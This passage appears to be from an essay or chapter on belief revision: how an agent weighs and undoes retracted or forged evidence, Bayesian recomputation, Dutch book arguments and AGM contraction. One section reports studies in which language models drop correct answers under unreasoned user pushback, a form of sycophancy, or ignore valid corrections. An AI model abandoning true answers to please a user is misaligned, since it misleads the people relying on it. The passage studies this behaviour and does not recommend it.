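Pollock and Gillies reply that an agent's beliefs and the logical relations among them are not enough to determine how it should revise them. Two agents might have the same beliefs about the laboratory, but one believes the assay was positive because the assistant reported it, and the other because it saw the plate. If both learn that the assistant never looked, only the first should give up that belief. A defender of Gärdenfors could answer that the belief is more entrenched for the agent that saw the plate. But then the entrenchment ranking has to contain the information that the reasons would have supplied, and the agent has to revise the ranking whenever its sources change.

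Doyle replies that any ranking detailed enough to recover the reasons takes at least as much work to update as the reasons themselves. He also denies that storing reasons leads an agent to discard too many beliefs, since his program was designed to change as few as it could. *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* later proved that the two theories are mathematically equivalent, so the choice between them depends largely on which information is easier to collect and keep up to date.

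An agent that expects retractions benefits from storing the reasons for its beliefs. A retraction identifies a source, so an agent that records its sources can look up which beliefs depended on it, while an agent with only a ranking must first work out how the retraction should change the ranking. In *From Doyle to AGM*, Almeida and Casals (2026) argue that the early record-keeping programs still hold useful lessons for builders of such agents. They note that the logical theories that followed offer little guidance on data structures or on where an agent's rankings should come from. They also see Doyle's records as a forerunner of belief bases, which list the beliefs an agent holds in their own right but not the consequences of those beliefs.

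## Deciding whether a retraction should be believed

A record of reasons shows an agent which beliefs depend on a report, but not whether to believe a message that withdraws the report. The message may be mistaken, or someone may have forged it. If the agent obeys every retraction, anyone who can send one can talk it out of the truth. A retraction is itself a report, so the agent should ask how likely it would be to arrive if the original record were wrong, and how likely if the record were right. (Some logical theories of belief revision likewise let an agent reject new information.)

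### What one retraction is worth

At the laboratory where the assistant always reads the plate but misreads it 2% of the time, a "positive" record has about a 0.085 chance of being wrong. Suppose that 90% of wrong records and 1% of right ones are retracted.

Out of 10,000 "positive" records, about 851 are wrong and 9,149 are right. The agent will see retractions of 766 wrong records and 91 right ones. The chance that a retracted record is wrong is therefore 766 out of 857, or about 0.89.

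Now suppose that someone starts attacking correct records, so that the agent sees retractions of 10% of them. The agent then sees 915 false retractions and 766 valid ones, so the chance that a retracted record is wrong is only 0.46.

| What the agent has seen | Chance the record is wrong | Credence in contamination |
|---|---|---|
| The record alone | 0.085 | 0.46 |
| A retraction, when 1% of right records draw one | 0.89 | 0.06 |
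| A retraction, when 10% of right records draw one | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| No retraction after the usual delay, at the 1% rate | 0.009 | 0.50 |

The rate of false retractions matters more than the rate at which the laboratory catches its errors. If retractions followed only 45% of wrong records and still 1% of right ones, a retraction would raise the chance that the record was wrong to 0.81. The false-retraction rate is also harder to know. Past audits can provide an estimate, but an attacker can quickly make it obsolete.

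The agent also needs to know how often the original source is wrong. If the assistant misread only one plate in a thousand, the chance that the record is wrong would be about 0.0045 before the retraction, and a retraction as trustworthy as the first one would raise it only to 0.29. The agent should then expect the record to be right and the retraction to be wrong.

### Who sent it, and who gains

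An admission from the assistant is valuable because the assistant may be the only person who knows what happened at the bench. But a careless or dishonest assistant may be no more reliable when withdrawing a record than when writing one. A second reading of the plate by an independent colleague doesn't depend on the assistant's care or honesty. If the colleague also errs 2% of the time, the second reading counts for as much as the first record.

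If a stranger objects to correct records as often as to wrong ones, an objection is no evidence that a record is wrong. The chance that the record is wrong stays at 0.085 however forcefully the stranger objects, though the objection may still remind the agent to check.

Who benefits from a retraction also matters. Suppose a forger wants to sell contaminated batches and attacks only the records that would stop the sale. Retractions now follow 19% of right records from contaminated batches and 1% of right records from clean ones. Half of the batches with a correct "positive" record are contaminated, so the overall rate is still 10%, and the chance that a retracted record is wrong is still 0.46. But the retraction is now itself evidence of contamination, so it raises the agent's credence in contamination from 0.46 to 0.52, whereas an indiscriminate attack would have lowered it to 0.28.

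### Waiting for a check

An agent that keeps credences can believe a retraction to a degree instead of accepting or rejecting it outright. It can hold a credence of 0.46 that the record is wrong, mark the record as disputed, and keep the batch in storage. A second reading of the plate is especially useful at this point, because it would move that credence to either 0.98 or 0.02.

In the meantime, the agent should avoid anything it cannot undo, such as shipping or destroying the batch. If shipping a contaminated batch is as bad as a hundred days of delay, then shipping at a credence of 0.28 has an expected loss of 28 days, and shipping at 0.06, the credence after the more trustworthy retraction, has an expected loss of 6 days. A one-day check is worth waiting for in both cases.

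An attacker can also exploit this caution by sending so many retractions that nothing ships. The agent can limit the damage by checking each record once and reopening it only for new evidence.

### Models that give way to an objection

A user who asks a language model "Are you sure?" without giving a reason is raising something like the stranger's objection. Models often respond by abandoning correct answers, a form of sycophancy. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) describes an early experiment by Laban and colleagues in which this question alone changed 46% of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks.

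Models do worse when a user persists. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who is confident, mistaken and never persuaded. This user asked 100 questions based on false assumptions, such as the idea that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and made a new argument at each turn. The researchers counted a model as giving in only if it asserted the false assumption as its own view.

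| Model | Gave in within 5 turns | Gave in within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |

The figures include the 2% to 8% of questions on which the model didn't state the correct position even at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the replies, and it agreed with a human on 88 of 100 sampled turns. Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's reasoning, the correct position still appeared there in 50% to 89% of the turns they analysed in which the model gave in, so those models often still had the right answer when they stopped defending it.

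A single doubt does less damage, though how much varies widely between models. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) gave models correct student work on engineering problems, along with a question in which the student insisted the work was wrong. On problems they had solved themselves, proprietary models rejected the correct work 12.4% of the time. The rate was 25.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.6% for the newer Gemini 4 Argon.

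An objection can prompt a model to find a real mistake, so a changed answer isn't always a failure. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations with eleven frontier models, with and without the user's objection, to isolate its effect. On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation after an objection. It showed its work in 15% of replies without an objection and in 70% to 91% under four of the six politely worded objections. At least 84% of those recalculations ended with the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly conceded without recalculating. When a user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, Haiku abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones.

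Whether an objection improves a model's answers can depend on whether the model has room to recalculate. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged the answers of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. When replies were limited to 96 tokens (word fragments), the model corrected 12% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8% of its right ones, and its accuracy fell slightly. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% and abandoned 14%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. The objection carried no information about the answer, so the improvement came from the model's own reconsideration. Reconsidering may not help when there is nothing to work out. *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of conversational question answering, found that challenges containing no information made correct answers wrong but did not correct wrong ones.

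### Models that resist valid corrections

Models also make the opposite error of failing to accept valid corrections. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.7 and several Llama models up to ten attempts at each problem. After each wrong attempt, another model that had the correct answer explained the mistake without revealing the answer. If they had used all of the feedback, even the best solvers' final accuracy would have been 15 to 25 points higher on competition mathematics and 3 to 8 points higher on hard science questions. Most of the remaining errors came from failure to use clear, accurate feedback. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept choosing the same one or two options after the feedback had ruled them out.

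Something similar happens when the correction comes from a machine. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), six small models working as agents each had a command fail and received the error message. All six became more likely to issue that exact command again. They repeated it word for word on 19% of items, compared with 0% before the failure, mainly because the command was now in their context to copy.

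One model can make both errors. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then told them that another model, with a stated accuracy, had chosen the other latitude. A Bayesian who is 80% sure of an answer, and hears the opposite from a source that is right 70% of the time, should drop to 63% and keep the answer. When Gemma 3 12B could not see its earlier answer, it lowered its confidence about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule allows and switched 85% of the time. When it could see that answer, it switched only 39% of the time, although the answer was not new evidence.

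### Trading one error against the other

Training a model to stand firm can reduce sycophancy, but it can also make the model worse at responding to real evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of training on four open models. On a fact-checking task, the trained Llama-3.1-8B abandoned correct answers under pressure less often, by 33 percentage points, but it also corrected wrong answers less often when given real evidence, by about 50 points. Training models both to resist pressure and to update on evidence only partly solved the problem.

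Prompts had a similar side effect in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026). Telling models to defer less to the user also made them less willing to accept information from sources described as reliable, though the instructions mentioned only the user. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, tested six methods on 23 open models that saw other models' answers. On a broad knowledge test, the strongest earlier method, which asks the model to reflect, stopped wrong peers from overturning an extra 7.9% of correct answers, but lost 15.3% of the corrections that right peers would have produced. Step-by-step reasoning improved both figures, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, but only in subjects where the models could reliably work out the answer on their own.

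*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) found a comparable limit using endorsements from experts or majorities that gave no reasons. On factual questions, GPT-4o accepted 21% of helpful endorsements and 6% of misleading ones. On moral questions, nine models together accepted 37% of each kind. The models' initial moral answers agreed with the benchmark half the time, about as often as guessing would, so they had little basis for telling good advice from bad.

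Lee gives a rule for when heeding objections improves a model's accuracy. Let *a* be the model's initial accuracy, *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects, and *k* the share of right answers it abandons. The change in accuracy is (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*, which is positive when *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). For given values of *c* and *k*, a model that starts out more accurate therefore gains less, or loses more. Qwen3-4B with long replies had an accuracy of 66%, below its break-even point of 76%, so heeding objections improved its accuracy.

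The rule treats both errors as equally bad. Per 100 questions, Qwen3-4B gained about 14.7 right answers and lost 9.0, so listening does more harm than good if losing a right answer is more than 1.6 times as bad as leaving a wrong one in place. The same reasoning applies to an agent deciding whether to keep or drop a record. If dropping a good record is nine times as bad as keeping a bad one, the agent should drop the record only when the chance that it is wrong is above 0.9. Even after the more trustworthy retraction of the assay, that chance is only 0.89, so the agent should keep the record.

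### Retracting a retraction

A retraction may be false, so the agent must be able to retract it too. *Honest but Wrong* (2026), a formal account of the ethics of assertion, treats a retraction as a further utterance because nobody can unsay the first one. An agent can likewise add the retraction to its log and keep the original record.

Suppose the more trustworthy retraction has arrived, and the chance that the record is wrong is 0.89. Then a message says the retraction was forged. If such messages follow 60% of false retractions and 5% of valid ones, the odds that the record is wrong fall by a factor of 12, and the chance drops to 0.41. A later message could raise it again. The agent doesn't have to treat any message as final, but it does need error rates for each kind of message, and it has to trust those rates for now, even though the audits they rest on could also be wrong.

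One answer is to fix the trusted sources in advance, such as by accepting retractions only from the head of the laboratory. This takes little effort, ends the regress, and keeps strangers from withdrawing anything. But if the head is mistaken, or someone steals the head's credentials, the agent cannot recover, just as an agent that conditioned on a false observation cannot. The agent must also verify who is speaking, which language models do badly if they rely on labels. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) gave simulated colleagues titles such as "team leader". The more colleagues had titles, the more often four open models adopted the answer those colleagues endorsed, whether it was right or wrong.

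Requiring several independent confirmations protects against a single bad source. If each sender retracts 90% of wrong records and 10% of right ones, one retraction puts the chance that the record is wrong at 0.46, two put it at 0.88 and three at 0.99. If one forger controls all three senders, the chance stays at 0.46. The requirement can also block a valid retraction when only the assistant knows what went wrong. Language models are also swayed too easily by how many peers disagree with them. In the experiment by Hussain and Nielbo, one wrong peer overturned 11% of a model's correct answers on the broad knowledge test, and four overturned 23%, although none of them gave a reason. Qu and colleagues recommend verifying what peers say instead of counting them, and one fresh reading of the plate is better evidence than several people repeating the same claim.

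With provisional trust, the agent gives each source a reliability and revises it as audits come in. This lets the agent recover when a source becomes unreliable, but recovery may be slow because a source with a long good history loses little trust after its first exposed forgery. A patient attacker could build trust by honestly retracting unimportant records, then forge a retraction of an important one. Repeated objections can also wear down trust that is always open to revision, as the 25-turn conversations showed, so the agent should count repeated objections from one source only once.

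Provisional trust is the best general policy of the three, because only it allows for mistakes about the sources. The other two are useful safeguards within it. The laboratory could accept retractions only from people whose identity it can verify, adjust its trust in each of them, and require a second reading before it ships a disputed batch.

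## Recomputing beliefs without the withdrawn observation

An agent that believes a retraction must then recompute its credences. The simplest method is to keep the starting prior and a list of every observation, delete the withdrawn one, and condition the prior on the rest.

### Deleting an entry and starting again

Suppose the laboratory wants to know how often a new filter removes a contaminant. The agent starts with a uniform prior, Beta(1,1), which treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The filter then succeeds in 8 trials and fails in 2. Adding the successes to the first parameter and the failures to the second gives Beta(9,3), which has a mean of 9/12, or 0.75.

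The agent then learns that someone made up three of the successes. It deletes them, goes back to Beta(1,1), and conditions on the remaining 5 successes and 2 failures. The result is Beta(6,3), with a mean of 6/9, or 0.67.

| What the agent does with the three reports | Opinion about the success rate | Mean | Credence that the filter works more than half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps them | Beta(9,3) | 0.75 | 0.97 |
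| Deletes them | Beta(6,3) | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Changes them to failures | Beta(6,6) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last row would be right only if the three trials had taken place and failed. Using it for trials that never happened confuses retracting an observation with negating it.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms described this method in 1983. He noted that each time an agent conditions, it loses the relative probabilities of the possibilities it rules out, so he proposed giving its probabilities a memory. With this memory, even a learner that deletes hypotheses can recover them. For example, the learner that threw out 512 combinations of reagents because of one false label gets them all back if it starts again without that label.

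Recomputing takes storage and time. An agent with a million observations may have to repeat nearly a million updates to retract one, though it can reduce this work by saving its credences at intervals and restarting from the last save before the withdrawn observation.

### Dividing out the likelihood

Often the agent can skip the repetition. As with Monday's phone call, it can divide out the withdrawn observation's contribution, here its likelihood under each hypothesis, and rescale. If the filter's success rate is p, each success has probability p and each failure 1 − p. After eight successes and two failures, the agent's credences are proportional to p^8 × (1 − p)^2. Dividing by p^3 for the three forged successes leaves p^5 × (1 − p)^2, which rescales to Beta(6,3) again.

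*Unlearning and Seyab's theorem* presents this as Bayes's theorem run backwards, hence the name. For the assay, where H is contamination and E is a positive result, it reads:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) / P(E given H)

The positive result had raised the credence in H to 0.5. The formula gives 0.18 × 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.1, which is the original prior. One speaker in the dialogue points out that the rules of probability relate credences with E to credences without it, regardless of which come first. The other speaker suspects a contradiction but cannot find one.

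Division requires the agent to know what it is removing. An agent that has kept only Beta(9,3) can subtract three successes if it is told that three successes were withdrawn. If it is told only that Tuesday's results were forged, it cannot determine the corrected posterior, which would be Beta(6,3) if those results were three successes and Beta(9,1) if they were two failures.

It also fails for any hypothesis under which the observation had zero likelihood. The deleted combinations of reagents have zero weight, and dividing zero by zero does not restore their old weights. The formula cannot recover the old credence in E either, because with E in place of H it reduces to P(E) = P(E). The agent can return to 0.18 only if it stored that number.

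Finally, the contribution of one observation can depend on the others. Suppose the agent thinks a new assistant is equally likely to read every plate perfectly or to record the result of a coin toss every time. The agent receives two records of the same plate in the assistant's name, both "positive". The first record multiplies the odds on a positive assay by 3, but the two together multiply them by only 5, because both are uninformative if the assistant tosses coins. The agent's credence in a positive assay is now 0.52.

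Then the agent learns that someone else forged the first record. If it divides the odds by 3, the factor it stored when that record arrived, its credence falls to 0.27. The correct credence is 0.40, because one genuine record remains and a single record from this assistant should multiply the prior odds by 3. To get 0.40, the agent would have to divide by 5/3, which it can work out only from a model of both records together, and with that model it could recompute its credence just as easily.

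### What the agent did because of the forgery

A forged report may lead the agent to order a genuine test. The agent should usually keep the test result when it withdraws the report, since the test's error rates don't depend on why anyone ordered it. The exception is when the forger knew what the test would show.

Suppose a batch has ten sampling points. Each tests positive with probability 0.9 if the batch is contaminated and 0.1 if it is clean, independently of the others. Repeating a test gives the same result. A forger who wants the batch rejected has tested all ten points and forges a report that sends the agent to a positive one. If the agent had picked a point at random, a positive result would have raised its credence in contamination from 0.1 to 0.5. But even a clean batch has at least one positive point 65% of the time, so a positive result at the point the forger chose should raise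 the credence only to about 0.15. The agent should therefore stop believing the forged report but remember that a forger chose the sampling point.

Recomputing also cannot supply the data the agent would have gathered if nobody had misled it. If the laboratory stopped testing the filter early because of the forged successes, the agent has only seven real trials and needs to run more.

Conclusions stored as data cause a different problem. Suppose after the ten trials the agent writes a note, "8 successes in 10", and later reads the note as a report of ten further trials. Its opinion becomes Beta(17,5). When the agent deletes the three forged successes from the original list, it gets Beta(14,5), with a mean of 0.74 instead of the correct 0.67, because the note still includes the forged successes and counts the seven real trials a second time. The agent can prevent this by keeping its conclusions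 out of the list of observations. Alternatively, it can record which observations each conclusion came from, as Doyle's program does, and rebuild the conclusion whenever one of them is withdrawn.

### What decides that something is no longer evidence

So far the agent has been told which entry to delete. Philosophers who allow agents to lose certainties largely agree on how to recompute beliefs after the deletion, but they disagree about what belongs on the list and why an entry should be removed.

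In *E = K, but what about R?*, Williamson equates an agent's evidence with the truths it knows. The probability of a hypothesis is its probability conditional on all of that knowledge. A proposition stops being evidence when the agent stops knowing it, so Williamson can say that 10,000 red draws should end your certainty about the black ball. The view agrees with ordinary conditioning as long as the agent loses no knowledge.

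On this view, if the misreported assay was actually negative, "the assay was positive" was never part of the agent's evidence, because nobody can know a falsehood. The agent was wrong to think it was evidence. Williamson argues that evidence must be true because one use of evidence is to rule out hypotheses, and false evidence would rule out true ones.

Agents often cannot tell what their evidence is. In Williamson's example, a zoo visitor sees a mule painted to look like a zebra and wrongly takes "I saw a zebra" to be part of his evidence. Williamson replies that rival theories have the same problem. For instance, if your evidence were what you can observe in your own mind, you would still often be unsure what it was. This reply doesn't help a designer much, because a program that quickly finds an entry in its log still can't tell from the search whether the entry is knowledge.

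Williamson also discusses an objection from Thomas Kelly, in which a demon makes someone seem to see a bloody knife that isn't there. She may know nothing that supports her belief, yet it seems more reasonable than one adopted on a whim. Williamson answers that she has good habits of forming beliefs, which failed her in unlucky circumstances. An agent's designer can build only the habits, and would still need to work out which habits of dropping evidence are good.

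Isaac Levi distinguished being certain of something from being unable to give it up. On Levi's view, an agent sees no serious possibility that its current certainties are false, but it can still have good reason to remove one. A new observation may contradict the others, or the agent may want to give a fair hearing to a theory that its certainties exclude. The agent keeps a standing rule that assigns credences to each possible set of certainties, so after removing E it can look up what to believe. Logical theories such as AGM address which other beliefs must be removed along with E. Keeping such a rule requires far more than a list of observations, and it remains puzzling why an agent that is certain of E would remove it, since by its own lights it would be giving up a truth.

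According to Wilson's (2014) review, *Michael G. Titelbaum*, Titelbaum's framework gives essentially the same results as conditioning a starting prior on whatever the agent is certain of at the time. An agent that has forgotten something conditions on fewer propositions. Titelbaum defends the rule by arguing that being certain of A while supposing B should lead to the same credences as being certain of B while supposing A. But whoever builds the model has to stipulate what the agent is certain of on each day, so the framework cannot derive Tuesday's loss of certainty from the assistant's admission. Rescorla similarly objects that Skyrms's method does not model what leads the agent to delete an observation.

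An agent with a good model of how reports go wrong can condition on the record and the admission together, so it doesn't need to judge the retraction separately. An agent without such a model does, but it can still recompute when it only partly believes the retraction. If it is 90% sure that the three successes were forged, given everything else it has seen, it can take a weighted average of the two results, 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 0.75, and expect the filter to work about 67.5% of the time.

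### Conditioning on events of probability zero

In Rescorla's proposal, the agent still becomes certain of what it observes and still updates by conditioning, but it can condition on events that it gave probability zero. Scientists do this routinely. When an astronomer learns an asteroid's speed, she conditions on one exact value out of a continuum, and each exact value had probability zero.

In 1933, the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov showed how to make sense of this by treating the event as one member of a family, such as all the possible speeds. A *regular conditional distribution* gives each member of the family a complete set of probabilities for everything else. The average of these probabilities, weighted by the probability of each member, must equal the original probabilities.

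Rescorla gives an example with a random point in a square, whose coordinates X and Y each lie between 0 and 1. In the left half of the square, the probability density is the same at every height. In the right half, the density is three times as great in the bottom half as in the top half. One claim about this point is "either X is not exactly 0.3, or Y is above 0.5".

1. The claim is false only if X is exactly 0.3 and Y is at most 0.5. That has probability zero, so the agent's credence in the claim is 1.
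2. The agent learns that X is exactly 0.3, and all its credence moves to the vertical line at that position.
3. The density is constant along the line, so half of the credence lies at or below a height of 0.5, where the claim is false. The agent's credence in the claim falls from 1 to one half.

Suppose the agent misread the instrument, and X was really 0.8. The agent assigned probability zero to 0.8 after the first reading, but it can still condition on that value. When X is 0.8, three quarters of Y's density lies in the bottom half, so the agent's credence that Y is at most 0.5 rises from one half to three quarters. The agent has lost its certainty that X was 0.3 without breaking the rule.

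To recompute its beliefs without the withdrawn observation, the agent must store conditional probabilities that its current credences do not determine. Once it is certain that the assay was positive, it could adopt any probability of contamination given a negative assay, because that probability has no weight in the average. Rescorla therefore adds a form of rigidity. The agent keeps its initial conditional probabilities of contamination, 0.5 given a positive assay and 0.012 given a negative one, and uses 0.012 if it learns that the result was negative. The conditional distributions must also be "proper", meaning, for example, that the distribution given X = 0.3 assigns probability 1 to X being 0.3. Some mathematical cases violate this condition, but Rescorla thinks they rarely if ever arise in practice.

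The method also lets an agent withdraw a conclusion when all the evidence was true. In another of Rescorla's examples, a rabid dog bites Pierre in nineteenth-century Paris. Pierre knows of no treatment and becomes certain that he will die within two years. A week later he receives Louis Pasteur's new vaccine. He had given probability zero to getting an effective vaccine, but he had a credence conditional on getting one, and his credence that he will die within two years falls from 1 to 1/2.

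Rescorla's rule works when a new certainty replaces an old one, or when the agent learns something more detailed to which it had given probability zero. It does not cover a scientist who learns only that her assistant is a pathological liar. That discovery is compatible with the reported value and may have had a positive probability all along, so conditioning on it leaves her certain of the value. If she decides that she should not have accepted the value and goes back to her old credences about it, the rule restores her other credences too. But Rescorla concedes that the rule does not explain why she made that decision, so the main problem remains for an agent that needs to retract evidence without replacing it.

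### Betting against an agent that takes evidence back

The Dutch book argument applies to any agent that plans to depart from ordinary conditioning. In the earlier examples, bookmakers made $3.60 from an agent that planned to underreact to an assay and 82 cents from one that planned to retract a certainty. Bacchus, Kyburg and Thalos (1989), in *Against Conditionalization*, set out Paul Teller's general recipe, which covers both cases. Suppose the agent plans to respond to learning E by adopting a credence in A that differs by y from the one conditioning prescribes. The bookmaker can then make a sure profit of y × P(E) dollars on a ticket that pays $1 if A is true. For the planned retraction, y was 0.82 and P(E), the chance of an admission, was 0.01, which gives 82 cents on a $100 ticket.

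The same recipe works against an agent that accepts fallible evidence with certainty. Bacchus and colleagues describe a scientist who admits that she may sometimes accept a false observation but gives each observation credence 1 once she accepts it. At the laboratory with a 2% error rate, the chance of a false "positive" record is 0.0164. An agent that knows this, and still plans to become certain of a positive assay when it reads "positive", loses $1.64 on a $100 ticket. Bacchus and colleagues conclude that the argument proves too much, since it implies that every scientist who admits to being fallible is irrational. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen accepts that such a scientist is irrational. For a designer, the lesson is that an agent that expects some false records should plan to stop at 0.915, the credence its error model supports.

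The recipe also assumes that the things the agent might learn exclude one another. Gallow shows in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* that when they overlap, a bookmaker can exploit an agent that conditions on them. Suppose a laboratory ran two assays, and the agent gives a credence of 1/3 to each of three possibilities: only the first was positive, only the second was, or both were. A colleague will truthfully tell the agent either that the first was positive or that the second was. Conditioning on either fact raises the agent's credence in "both" to 1/2. The bookmaker can therefore buy a $1 ticket on "both" from the agent for 33 cents and sell it back later for 50 cents, for a sure profit of 17 cents.

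Matthias Hild proposes conditioning on the report you received instead of on the fact reported. If the colleague chooses at random when both were positive, the credence in "both" then stays at 1/3 and the bookmaker makes nothing. Gallow objects that agents do not always know exactly what they have learned. For example, someone may have tampered with your memory without leaving you any evidence. He concludes that a defender of conditioning must either restrict the rule to cases without overlap or deny that being open to a sure loss is always irrational. Either way, the betting argument cannot support conditioning as a universal rule.

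The bookmaker must also know in advance which way the agent will depart from conditioning. Suppose your credence in a claim is 0.6, and you buy a $1 ticket on it for 60 cents. New evidence lowers your credence to 0.4, and you buy a $1 ticket against the claim for another 60 cents. You lose 20 cents whether or not the claim is true, but Gallow points out that nobody could have planned this, because the evidence might have raised your credence instead. Nor could anybody plan a sure loss for an agent that withdraws an observation for a reason it never anticipated. The argument applies only to retractions that the agent has planned for, which it could have included in its error model.

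Bacchus and colleagues add that an agent needs only deductive logic to see that a set of bets guarantees a loss, and can then refuse it. Their deeper complaint is that conditioning fixes in advance how much every piece of evidence will count. They imagine someone who expects two equally matched runners to tie, then hears that one of them won, but not which. One runner badly needed to win, and the listener had given little weight to motivation. Bacchus and colleagues think the listener could reasonably decide that giving it so little weight was a mistake, and favour that runner. A Bayesian could answer that a better prior would have included this possibility, but an agent has to use the prior it has.

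In another reply, David Christensen denies that losing money over time shows that beliefs are irrational. Two people who disagree can also jointly lose to a bookmaker without either being irrational. He also asks why your own earlier credences should count for more than those of someone you respect equally.

In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz (2025) defends rules that connect an agent's beliefs over time. He argues that if any state of mind could reasonably follow any other, a creature made of one-second segments of different people would be rational, although we would hardly recognise it as an agent. He also uses Dutch books against the view, which he attributes to Williamson among others, that an agent's beliefs should always match its present evidence.

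In one of his cases, a treasure is equally likely to be in a red, a green or a blue chest. You look into the red chest on Monday and the green one on Tuesday. If you see the treasure, someone alters your memory that night so that you remember an empty chest. By Wednesday you remember two empty chests wherever the treasure is. Suppose only genuine memories count as evidence. If the treasure is in the blue chest, both memories are genuine, and your credence in blue should be close to 1. Otherwise only one memory is genuine, and your credence in blue should be 1/2. Either way, it rises from 1/3. A bookmaker can therefore sell you a ticket on Sunday for 67 cents that pays $1 if the treasure is not in the blue chest, and buy it back on Wednesday for at most 50 cents.

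Schwarz thinks you should stay at 1/3 for each chest. If someone may have altered a program's log in this way, the program would also arrive at 1/3 for each by conditioning on what the log contains, because the entries would be the same in all three cases.

More generally, Schwarz holds that you should not revise a belief in response to information you already considered irrelevant to it. An agent that recomputes its beliefs from a list of evidence may drop entries to save space, as when the robot maps merge old evidence, but that is no reason to doubt what those entries supported. Before dropping them, the agent should save the credences they led to and use those as the prior for later recomputation. It should recompute as if an entry had never arrived only when someone has withdrawn it.

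## Removing a belief from a logical system

Recomputing from a prior requires probabilities and a list of observations. An agent with neither may still have a set of sentences it believes, and when one of them loses its support, the agent has to decide which others to give up. The standard theory for making this decision is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) traces it partly to earlier work by Alchourrón and Makinson on changes in legal codes, where repealing one law raises a similar question about the laws that depend on it.

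In AGM, an agent's beliefs form a *belief set*, which contains everything that follows logically from its members. An agent that believes the assay was positive therefore also believes that the assay was positive or it is raining in Paris. No one draws all these conclusions, so Levi interprets the belief set as what the agent is committed to believing.

### Expansion, contraction and revision

AGM has three operations on a belief set K:

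- *Expansion*, written K + p, adds the sentence p and everything that now follows. It removes nothing, so the result may be inconsistent.
- *Contraction*, written K ÷ p, removes p and enough other beliefs that the rest no longer imply p.
- *Revision*, written K * p, adds p and removes enough other beliefs to keep the set consistent.

Contraction comes closest to retraction, because the agent stops believing p without starting to believe that p is false. It is also the difficult step in revision, which the Levi identity defines as K * p = (K ÷ not-p) + p. To revise by "the assay was negative", the agent first gives up "the assay was positive" and then adds the new sentence.

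The theory sets conditions, called postulates, that any acceptable contraction procedure must meet, but it doesn't prescribe a specific procedure. Four of these postulates matter most here.

| Postulate | Contraction by p | Revision by p |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The agent no longer believes p, unless p is a logical truth | The agent believes p |
| Inclusion | The agent gains no new beliefs | The agent gains nothing beyond what K + p contains |
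| Vacuity | If the agent did not believe p, nothing changes | If p is compatible with K, the agent simply adds it |
| Recovery | Adding p again restores every original belief | (none) |

The Success postulate requires an AGM agent to accept every input, as a conditioning agent does, so it cannot weigh new information and turn it down. A forged report fools it just as easily, and so does a forged correction. Unlike a conditioning agent, however, an AGM agent can give up the input later.

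Inclusion also means that contraction does not undo a revision. Suppose an agent believed a batch was clean, then accepted a report that it was contaminated. If the agent now contracts by "the batch is contaminated", it has no opinion about the batch, because the revision already removed "the batch is clean" and contraction cannot add beliefs. If the agent had never received the report, it would still believe the batch was clean. To recover that belief, it needs information beyond its current belief set, such as the reasons that a truth maintenance system stores.

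### A contraction by hand

Suppose an agent believes only that the assay was positive and that the batch is contaminated, plus whatever follows from these. If it contracts by "the assay was positive", it cannot keep all its other beliefs, because two of them, "the batch is contaminated" and "if the batch is contaminated, the assay was positive", together imply the sentence being removed.

To keep as much as possible, the agent can retain either "contaminated" or the link between the assay and contamination. It can also be more cautious and keep only what those two options share.

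| Original belief | Keep "contaminated" | Keep the link | Keep what both share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and contaminated | no | no | no |
| Positive | no | no | no |
| Contaminated | yes | no | no |
| Positive or contaminated (or both) | yes | no | no |
| Positive exactly when contaminated | no | yes | no |
| If contaminated, then positive | no | yes | no |
| If positive, then contaminated | yes | yes | yes |
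| Logical truths | yes | yes | yes |

These eight rows cover everything the agent believes, counting logically equivalent sentences as one. AGM's main construction, *partial meet contraction*, works the same way for larger sets. It lists the largest subsets that do not imply p, uses a selection function to choose the best of them, and keeps the sentences common to all the chosen subsets. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that this construction satisfies the basic postulates for contraction, and that every operation that satisfies them is a partial meet contraction.

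Which column is correct depends on why the agent thought the batch was contaminated. The agent should keep "contaminated" if someone had seen mould in the batch, but not if it had inferred contamination from the assay. The belief set is the same in both cases, so the selection function has to distinguish them.

### The Cleopatra problem

The belief "if the assay was positive, the batch is contaminated" survives in every column of the table. So if the agent later accepts "positive" again, it will also believe "contaminated" again. Recovery requires this, but the result is not always sensible.

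In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, you read in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A knowledgeable friend tells you that the book is a historical novel, so you stop believing that she had a child. Then a reliable source tells you that she did have a child. By Recovery, you must again believe that she had both a son and a daughter, although your only source for that was the novel. This happens because you still believe "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son", which followed from your earlier belief that she had a son. The contraction did not remove this conditional because it did not help to imply that she had a child.

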